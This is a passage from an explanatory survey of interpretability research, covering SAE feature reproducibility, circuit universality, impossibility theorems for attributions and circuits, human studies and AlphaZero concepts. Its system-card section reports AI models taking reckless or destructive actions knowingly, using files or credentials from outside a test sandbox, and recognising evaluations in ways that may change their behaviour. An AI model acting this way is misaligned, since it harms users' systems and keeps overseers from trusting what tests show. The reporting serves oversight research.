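The number of heads doesn't grow steadily with model size either. He et al. tested three Qwen2.5 models on recalling countries' capitals, using statistical tests that limit the risk of a false claim. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate. The 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models needed three heads, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two. A result from a small model therefore can't simply be scaled up to a larger one, even within the same model family.

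### Training a dictionary twice

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself a trained network, so its features may vary with its own seed even if the language model stays the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies of this effect. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and others (2026) found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that do recur across seeds.

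A dictionary can change in this way without changing the space it covers. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another might use the same three directions turned by 60 degrees. Each direction in the first has a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with any direction in the second, so no feature in one dictionary closely matches a feature in the other. Both dictionaries still cover the same plane, so the plane is a fact about the language model, while the choice of three directions depends on the SAE.

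Ghosh and colleagues studied whether more training data makes individual features more reproducible. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the features one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible, once for the directions that the features read and once for the directions they write. A feature has a counterpart if both pairings choose the same partner. It counts as shared if both cosine similarities are also above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

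| Training tokens | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: counterpart | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but most of their features still failed the stricter test. Unless a feature and its counterpart are highly similar, they may respond to unrelated things. In one pair with medium similarity, the smaller SAE's feature responded to medical topics and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both responded to comparatives such as "more than".

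This experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed, so 29% and 47% aren't estimates of how much two full-sized SAEs with different seeds would share. In two of the three pairs the paper describes, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, different seeds might give even less overlap. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries will eventually agree given enough data, but only if training finds the best dictionary and there is just one. Feature splitting gives some reason to doubt that there is just one.

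A claim about one SAE feature, such as "Gemma has a feature for medical topics", needs to be checked against a second SAE, but the check is unnecessary for someone who only wants good reconstructions.

### The case for universality

Some researchers hope that most findings will recur across models. Trott quotes a 2020 essay in which Olah and others imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that people could consult for any model. If features and circuits are universal in this way, studying one network carefully is an efficient way to learn about many. If they aren't, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and start again whenever developers replace them.

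Induction heads are the best candidates so far. An induction head continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. It works together with a head that attends to the previous token:

1. Early in a text, the model reads "Aunt Sally". At "Sally", the previous-token head records that the token before was "Aunt".
2. Later, the model reads "Aunt" again. The induction head looks for a position with the record "the token before was Aunt", and finds "Sally".
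3. It copies "Sally" into the prediction for the next token.

This is the kind of step that the attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" left out, because the researchers had frozen the attention.

According to Trott, researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes. The heads develop along similar paths during training and tend to appear at similar relative depths. They also connect to other components in similar ways, though this is partly true by definition, since an induction circuit has to include a previous-token head. These findings meet four of his five criteria. He suggests two reasons for this success. Repeated sequences are common in text, so copying is directly useful for predicting the next token. Researchers also defined these heads by what they do with tokens, rather than starting from a human concept and hoping that the network uses it.

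Both reasons also limit what induction heads can show about universality. It's not surprising that networks trained on text all learn such a simple and useful operation. A circuit for a rarer skill, or one with several equally good solutions, is less likely to recur. The small networks that add numbers with remainders sometimes learn different algorithms for the same sums.

Other evidence supports universality in what components do, but much less in which components do it. Researchers have found "successor heads", described by Bayat Makou and colleagues, in several model families. A 2024 study by Tigges, Hanna and others, discussed in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), followed circuits through training and across sizes of Pythia. The overall mechanisms stayed consistent, but the individual components carrying them out changed considerably. Biderman and colleagues conclude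 that "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is the wrong kind of claim for a general theory. It may be true of one network, but a theory needs descriptions that also hold for others.

### Explaining a structure by its training

Biderman and colleagues argue that a scientific explanation has to come from studying training, and that repeating an analysis on more finished networks isn't enough. They want interpretability researchers, who mostly ask what a network computes, to ask why training produced that computation, because the answer would apply to every network that the same process produces. They propose three increasingly hard tests of progress: predicting a property of a network before training ends, changing training to prevent an unwanted property, and designing training to produce a desired one.

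Their best example is an experiment on grammar by Chen and others (2024). Language models suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure, and soon afterwards became much better at grammar. The timing could have been a coincidence, so the researchers changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it caused the later improvement. Because the experiment intervened on training, it supports a claim about how such models learn. Results from ablating a head in a finished model apply only to that model.

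Studying how a network trains can also show that a structure is less important than it seems. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class, which once made them look like good building blocks for explanations. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that found such neurons harm performance, and an explanation that they are left over from early training. Someone who looked only at the finished network would have seen interpretable neurons but not their origin.

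The link between induction heads and a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt can change during training. Induction heads form at about the same point as this ability improves, which suggested that they cause it. But Biderman and colleagues also cite findings that the ability can be limited to an early stage of training, and that models that have memorised a task rely less on induction heads for it. A study of one saved copy of a model could therefore find a strong or a weak link, depending on when the developers saved it.

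The strongest reply is that many people need to understand a particular model rather than models in general. Biderman and colleagues accept that knowing why a model gave a certain output is useful to companies, and that safety work can't wait for a complete theory. Their claim that such knowledge is scientifically limited is fair if the aim is a general theory. It's less convincing when someone wants to know whether a deployed model has a hidden goal, since they couldn't settle that from an account of how training usually goes.

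Trott discusses another reply, that automated tools may soon analyse each new model from scratch, so nobody would have to generalise from old ones. He answers that researchers would still need a way to describe how the models resemble each other and differ. Automation also still takes a lot of computing. Extracting the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours on graphics processors, for one simple task and models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

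Few developers publish what such comparisons require, though Pythia and OLMo 2 are among the exceptions. Retraining a large commercial model with several seeds would be extremely expensive, so people who study one usually have a single set of weights and can't check a finding against other seeds. They can still repeat the search for a circuit on prompts with a different structure, test each circuit on the prompts that produced the others, and train a second sparse autoencoder.

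## Theory: what activations and finite experiments cannot settle

Repeating an experiment reduces chance error, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same results. Several groups have proved that common interpretability methods can have this problem. Each proof relies on assumptions about the network, and other results show that stronger assumptions can make a question answerable again.

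### Attributions and changes to the input

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed, for example whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at such questions. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

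- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

With one feature and one baseline input, completeness leaves no choice, because the attribution has to be the difference between the two outputs. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare f(x) = x with

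g(x) = 1.5 relu(x) − 2.5 relu(x − 0.8)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get an attribution of 1. But raising the input to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.9, so nobody could tell from the attribution whether the output would rise or fall.

The proof extends this trick. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by adjusting the function further away, where the baseline lies. It follows that any rule for reading a behaviour off the attribution satisfies

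specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood and that the possible models include functions like g. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

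Trained networks might be easier to interpret than the least favourable model, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions showed which direction of change in a feature raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients did better on some tabular datasets, but not on images. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they use no baseline, and for small enough changes they always show whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

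The safest remedy is to change the feature and run the model again. If the output has a known maximum rate of change, enough runs will probably find any effect above a chosen size. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

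When features are correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. If income and savings rise and fall together, for example, one model may rely on income and another on savings. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model must then differ between them, so it cannot be stable across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such correlations no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once. This does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single model.

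### Many explanations for one small network

Circuit research faces a similar question about whether its criteria single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate circuit. Their main task was "exclusive or" (XOR), where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on.

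A network with four hidden units shows how several explanations can pass the same test. Its inputs a and b are 0 or 1, and its units are

p = relu(a − b), q = relu(b − a), r = relu(a + b), s = relu(a + b − 1)

The output is p + q + r − 2s, and anything above 0.5 means yes.

| a, b | p, q | r, s | p + q | r − 2s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
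| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair p and q gives the right answers on its own, and so does the pair r and s. The first circuit checks for "a without b" or "b without a", and the second for "at least one, but not both". Even the label for r is open, because its activation can be 0, 1 or 2. A cut-off of 0.5 makes r a detector for "at least one", and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it a detector for "both". Either label is consistent with the full network's answers, because p and q are enough to determine those answers.

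Trained networks contain far more alternatives. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, and an average of 536 consistent ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for units whose behavior under interchange interventions matched each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

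When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

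These numbers partly reflect a lenient test. The four-unit network contains both circuits, and a full explanation would include both. The test accepts either one because it checks only whether a circuit works alone, not what the rest of the network does. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out. In this network, removing p and q would show that the network still works without them. Their removal would also settle the label for r, since only "at least one" explains the remaining answers. But the 159 matches had already passed a test based on interventions, so interventions don't always leave a single explanation.

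Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and an explanation of a network could similarly be useful without being the only one. That is a good answer for someone who wants to predict or control the network, but it's less satisfactory if the goal is to learn which algorithm the network runs.

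### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses interchange interventions and a linear map to find where a network stores an algorithm's intermediate values. The underlying theory, causal abstraction, doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, researchers can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

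- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer.
- Every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, each input produces unique activations, so a complex enough map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input, calculates the algorithm's intermediate value and stores it in one coordinate, while the other coordinates keep the rest of the information. After the researchers swap that coordinate, the reverse map picks activations that make the network give the predicted output. The third assumption ensures that such activations exist. Because the map carries out the algorithm, the test gives no information about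 how the network solves the task.

The problem also appeared in experiments on cases the theorem doesn't cover. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their candidate algorithm first records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the answer. With an invertible neural network as the map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

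A lookup table may fail on inputs it doesn't contain. When the researchers tested the map on names missing from its training data, its accuracy was low. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, but new prompts with familiar names aren't enough, because the maps passed that test.

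### How far a task determines the representation

Networks with the same function can have different representations. For example, a network that multiplies a single input by w₁ and then by w₂ returns the input unchanged whenever w₁w₂ = 1, so its weights could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. Braun and colleagues also studied which pressures would remove this freedom in linear networks.

These two solutions give the same output for every input, so they are equally accurate on new data and equally affected by noise in the input. But if each weight has independent random noise with variance σ², the expected squared error for an input of 1 is

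σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

Ignoring the tiny last term, that is 2σ² for the first solution and about 100σ² for the second. Only noise in the weights favours one solution over the other. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that robustness to weight noise forces a network to use a representation that reflects the task, while accuracy on new data and robustness to input noise do not.

The hidden activations of a ReLU network can also change without changing its predicted labels. Braun and colleagues altered a digit classifier until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, yet its predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. In their simulations with linear networks, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on whether the representations reflected the task than on whether the networks computed the same function.

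*Contravariance Theory* makes the opposite case, that a hard enough task leaves networks little choice. It starts from two networks with similar architectures whose activations are related by a linear map plus a constant, both just before a layer's ReLUs and at the next layer. Each ReLU unit puts a bend in the function at the inputs where it switches on. Such a map can't remove a bend, so the two networks need units that bend at the same inputs. The theorem states that

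share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the first network's layer, and m is the fewest bends that a network of this architecture needs in that layer to solve the task. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 bends, at least 80% of the units have a counterpart in the other network that is identical except for scale.

The theorem guarantees much less for easy tasks. The function |z| bends only at z = 0, so m is 1 and the theorem guarantees a match for only one of network A's two units. Both of A's units bend at 0, but only one of B's does, because B's other unit never switches off within the range.

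A second set of theorems shows that if a linear map relates the last layers of two minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task, linear maps must also relate all their earlier layers. The paper concludes that separate networks, and perhaps brains, probably have to converge on similar solutions, and that the choice of similarity measure then matters little. The second conclusion is doubtful for CKA, because rescaling a single unit can lower CKA without changing the network's output.

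### The cost of certifying a claim

Even if two explanations predict different results, the difference may be too small for a realistic number of experiments. He and colleagues calculate how many interventions researchers need to certify a claim, such as "swapping these two heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time". The number depends on the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. With one type of experiment, its information distance from the real mechanism is

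D* = smallest value of KL(P ‖ P′) over all mechanisms that falsify the claim

P is the distribution of results from the real mechanism, P′ is the distribution from a rival mechanism, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If several types of experiment are available, researchers can choose the mix that makes D* largest.

If D* is zero, no number of these experiments can certify the claim. If it is positive, a procedure that eventually certifies the true claim, but would certify a false one with probability at most α, needs an average of at least

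ln(1/α) / D*

interventions. For α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is 3.00/0.01, or about 300. The idea of the proof is that one experiment adds about D*, on average, to the logarithm of the odds against the closest rival. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20, which is 3.00. He and colleagues also give a procedure that comes as close as desired to the minimum when α is very small.

The table applies the formula to the claim that a swap succeeds more than 90% of the time.

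| Real success rate | D* | Minimum average number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0167 | about 180 |
| 94% | 0.0102 | about 290 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | about 5,200 |

The number of tests needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the real rate and the threshold. In audits of small recurrent networks and GPT-2-family language models, the number of tests used followed this pattern and was 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

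He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered their claims and cost predictions in advance, and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, as well as a mechanism for refusing requests. The cost was within the predicted range in 89% of cases. This shows that researchers can establish precise claims about real language models with a known risk of error.

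But a certificate covers only the claim as written, and only the kinds of prompts and interventions in the experiment. The claim that a circuit needs at most two heads is true if at least one pair of heads works, so certifying it doesn't rule out other pairs or explain what the heads compute. In the four-unit XOR network, researchers could certify that p and q are sufficient, and also that r and s are. Certification therefore addresses uncertainty from limited data, but not the problem Méloux and colleagues found, that many explanations can be valid at once.

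### What linearity, minimality and access assume

Restricting DAS to linear maps makes a lookup table much harder to build. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's ability at the task. But the restriction assumes that the network stores the relevant value linearly. This assumption isn't always safe, since Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle.

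A failed linear search is also hard to interpret. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, linear maps found the intermediate results easily in the first two layers but much less well in the third. Flexible maps found them in all three, so the third layer might store them in a nonlinear form. This is weak evidence, though, because a flexible map also scored over 80% on an untrained version of the network. Linear maps can also perform part of the task themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues found no general rule for choosing the map and recommend deciding case by case.

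Minimality assumes that a network has few or no spare units. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a rival explanation. Spare units also weaken the contravariance theorem's guarantee, because they raise d but not m. Large networks often have many spare units, and m is hard to calculate for a real task because it is a minimum over all possible solutions.

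Training may still push networks towards simpler solutions. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure for small weights could explain why separately trained networks often look alike. Experiments are needed to show how strong this effect is. Small networks trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, sometimes learn different algorithms, so ordinary training doesn't always lead to the same solution.

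Researchers with access to a network's internals need fewer assumptions about how it stores information, but they have to be able to reach the right parts. He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose output probabilities matched for every input at a chosen delay, so D* is zero for telling them apart by inputs and outputs at that delay. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

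Partial access to a network can make a question impossible to answer. A study by He and colleagues examined integrated information, which a theory of consciousness uses to measure how far a system works as a whole. When one of a network's four units went unrecorded, the same data were consistent with values from 0 to 1.13 bits, almost the full possible range. In a network with two hidden units, longer recordings couldn't show how reliable each hidden unit was, but setting one of them directly could. People who can use a commercial model only through its public interface can change its inputs and test how its answers respond, but they can't set its internal units.

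## Studies with people and use on deployed models

An explanation can describe a network correctly and still be useless to the reader. Researchers test whether an explanation is useful by showing people an explanation of one unit or feature and asking them to predict how that unit or feature responds to a new input.

### Predicting what a unit responds to

Borowski and colleagues introduced the standard version of this experiment for image models. Participants see the images that activate a unit most and those that activate it least, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the experiment on 80 units from each of nine models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret.

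Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that people can answer some questions on this test correctly without understanding the unit. They replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. The 62 participants who saw units from ResNet-50 were still right 60% of the time, and the 46 who saw units from a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, were right 53.6% of the time. Knowing what a unit does not respond to was enough to rule out some wrong answers. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their ranking.

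The flaw matters less when researchers compare two explanations of the same network, because both have the same baseline. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the two-image test with 174 participants to compare methods of feature visualisation, which generate an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. Participants who saw images from a newer method, MACO, were more likely to choose correctly than those who saw images from an older one. *VITAL* (2025) tested another new method on 58 people. In one task they had to describe the generated image in their own words, which they could not do by elimination. The median similarity score of the descriptions was more than 0.2 higher for the new method than for the other methods.

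Colin and colleagues also tested people without multiple-choice questions. They extracted features from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and showed participants a generated image for each feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it is active. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Another group described the feature in writing. After quality checks, 377 participants and about 13,400 responses remained.

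The score for a click depends on p, the share of the photograph's pixels with a lower activation than the clicked one, and on m, the same share for a pixel of average activation:

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below average. A click on a pixel with higher activation than 90% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a pixel of average activation, although Colin and colleagues treat it as chance. Random clicks on this photograph would average only 0.35. The scale therefore gives somewhat low scores to features that are active in a small area, so the higher scores of models with such features are more convincing.

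| Model | Clicks (0 to 100) | Fit of description to images | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

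The two supervised models learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on both clicks and descriptions. Descriptions of a different feature have an average fit of 0.19, so the differences in that column are larger than they look. Participants were most confident with DINOv2 but had nearly the worst results with it, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is a poor guide to whether they do.

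Performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable a model was, but six models are too few to rule out a connection. The interpretability scores also depend on how well each model's SAE worked.

Studies like this need many people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants took 25 minutes on average to interpret just two SAE features, one for bare branches and one for water. The participants in all of these experiments also predicted what one unit or feature responds to, not what the network would decide, so someone could pass every trial without knowing why the classifier called a mud turtle a traffic light.

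### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In these experiments, people try to recognise something in what a network has learned. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues instead searched AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, for concepts that chess players don't yet have.

They had no labels for such concepts, so they used AlphaZero's own preferences. They took positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero's search picks one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and searched for a direction v in the network's activations with

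the smallest possible Σ|v_i|, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move

z⁺ is the vector of activations for a position in the chosen line, and z⁻ is the vector for the matching position in a rejected line. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero. As written, a v of all zeros would also satisfy the inequality, so a working version must include some minimum difference. They reversed the inequality for plans whose purpose is to avoid something.

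This produces many directions, most of them useless, and two filters removed them:

- **Can another network learn it?** The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify the concept, then checked whether it chose the same moves as the full version in new positions. They used only earlier versions that had agreed with the full one less than 20% of the time before the lessons. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
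- **Is it new?** They tried to rebuild v from the network's activations in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and again from as many positions from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

About 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The novelty filter is the weaker of the two because it tests what occurs in human games, and a grandmaster may know an idea well but seldom get to play it.

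Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and solved new ones. The share of puzzles on which each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each round had only 12 or 16 puzzles per grandmaster, so the four together matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its lines and 24 of 52 afterwards.

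In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This leaves Black's pawn on h6, where it weakens the king's position. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. This grandmaster matched none of AlphaZero's moves in the concept's first four puzzles and two in the last four.

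The grandmaster did not learn another concept, playing for space while behind in material. They found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected it in a similar position afterwards.

All four players improved, but they may have learned something more general than the concepts, such as that AlphaZero tends to choose slow, unnatural-looking moves. The student networks also improved on random positions, though less than on positions that illustrated the concept. Schut and colleagues had a comparison group of networks trained on random positions, but no comparison group for the grandmasters, and the puzzles before and after the lesson may have differed in difficulty. The study therefore gives good evidence that AlphaZero has plans that strong players overlook but can appreciate once they see them, and weaker evidence that the players learned these particular concepts.

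The concepts were also partly familiar. The researchers measured how each new direction relates to the directions for known concepts, and the bishop concept was most strongly linked to space and recapturing. Much of the novelty was in how AlphaZero combined and prioritized known ideas.

### New words

The grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody named the concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that we need new words for machine concepts. They reason that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so an existing word will often fit a machine's concept badly, and a researcher who uses it anyway will read the human meaning into the network. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

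Their demonstration adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. A user can then put the word in an ordinary prompt. One such word controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes repeated answers more varied.

People already had the concepts of length and variety, so this shows a model learning a word for a human concept. It is harder for a person to learn a word for a concept that only the model has. A new word for one of AlphaZero's directions would let players refer to it, but they would still need the puzzles to learn what it means.

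People may also understand a feature without having a word for it. Colin and colleagues found features that participants could locate in a photograph but not describe well, and others that they could describe well but not locate. Across the six models, average click and description scores had a correlation of 0.84, but these averages reveal little about individual features. A study that accepts only verbal labels will count some features as meaningless that people could have learned to recognise.

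### Internal analysis in system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the tests it ran on the model, includes a section on the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the card, an automated system picked out training transcripts in which the activity of selected SAE features was in the top 1% of their range. In one transcript, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active on words such as "dishonest".

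A threshold like this always picks out some transcripts, so it is best treated as a way to choose which ones to read. As with Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for lying, the label doesn't show what state the model is in.

Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion about Mythos 5 in the June 2026 card. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that the internal analysis indicates the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them. A behavioural test can record that a model deleted a database, but it can't easily show whether the model mistook the deletion for a routine step. The remedy depends on whether the model made that mistake, because teaching it which actions are destructive won't help if it already knows.

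The cards' other main finding concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models only sometimes write down this suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same set of notes, reports that the internal analysis of Mythos Preview found signs of it in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

The figure for the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is higher, on a stricter definition. Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026 together with Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same model with stronger safeguards. The blogger cheema (2026) explains the scoring in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects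 the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model isolated. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. The new model may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test more often. Anthropic states that the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

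cheema's main criticism is that the card barely estimates how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% can't answer this, because a judge who sees suspicion followed by a choice hasn't shown that one caused the other. An intervention could, if researchers suppressed the internal signs of suspicion and ran the same tests again. Anthropic has worked on evaluation awareness in this way before, with a Claude Sonnet model. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites that work as a case where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

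The judge is another weak point. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, objects that most of the evaluators are models from the same family as the one they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it very unlikely that the company has failed to notice severe misalignment that its models show across all situations. But it acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common, and models better at acting covertly, than the company believes, and that harmful tendencies confined to certain situations may be harder to find than it expects. An internal analysis of test transcripts is also most likely to miss these situation-specific tendencies, since the relevant activity might never occur in a test.

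Anthropic's overall risk rating changed for a different reason. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of its Fable 5 model as very low. By September the rating was "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so it was prompted by the models' behavior rather than by a discovery in their activations.

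### DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They wanted a detector that also works on kinds of prompts it hasn't seen. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, an unsigned summary, explains why SAEs looked promising. If the harmful prompts in the training data happen to be longer than the harmless ones, an ordinary probe may learn to detect length. A probe limited to a few SAE features, such as those for weapons or poisons, should be less likely to learn such accidental patterns. The team tested this on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

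The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect and needed much less compute. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had a similar experience. SAEs at first seemed good at finding accidental correlations and flaws in datasets, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

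These results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect something researchers can already label, and the AxBench detection scores support the same conclusion. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs to discover something nobody has labelled, because an ordinary probe can't be trained without labels.

### Pragmatists and their critics

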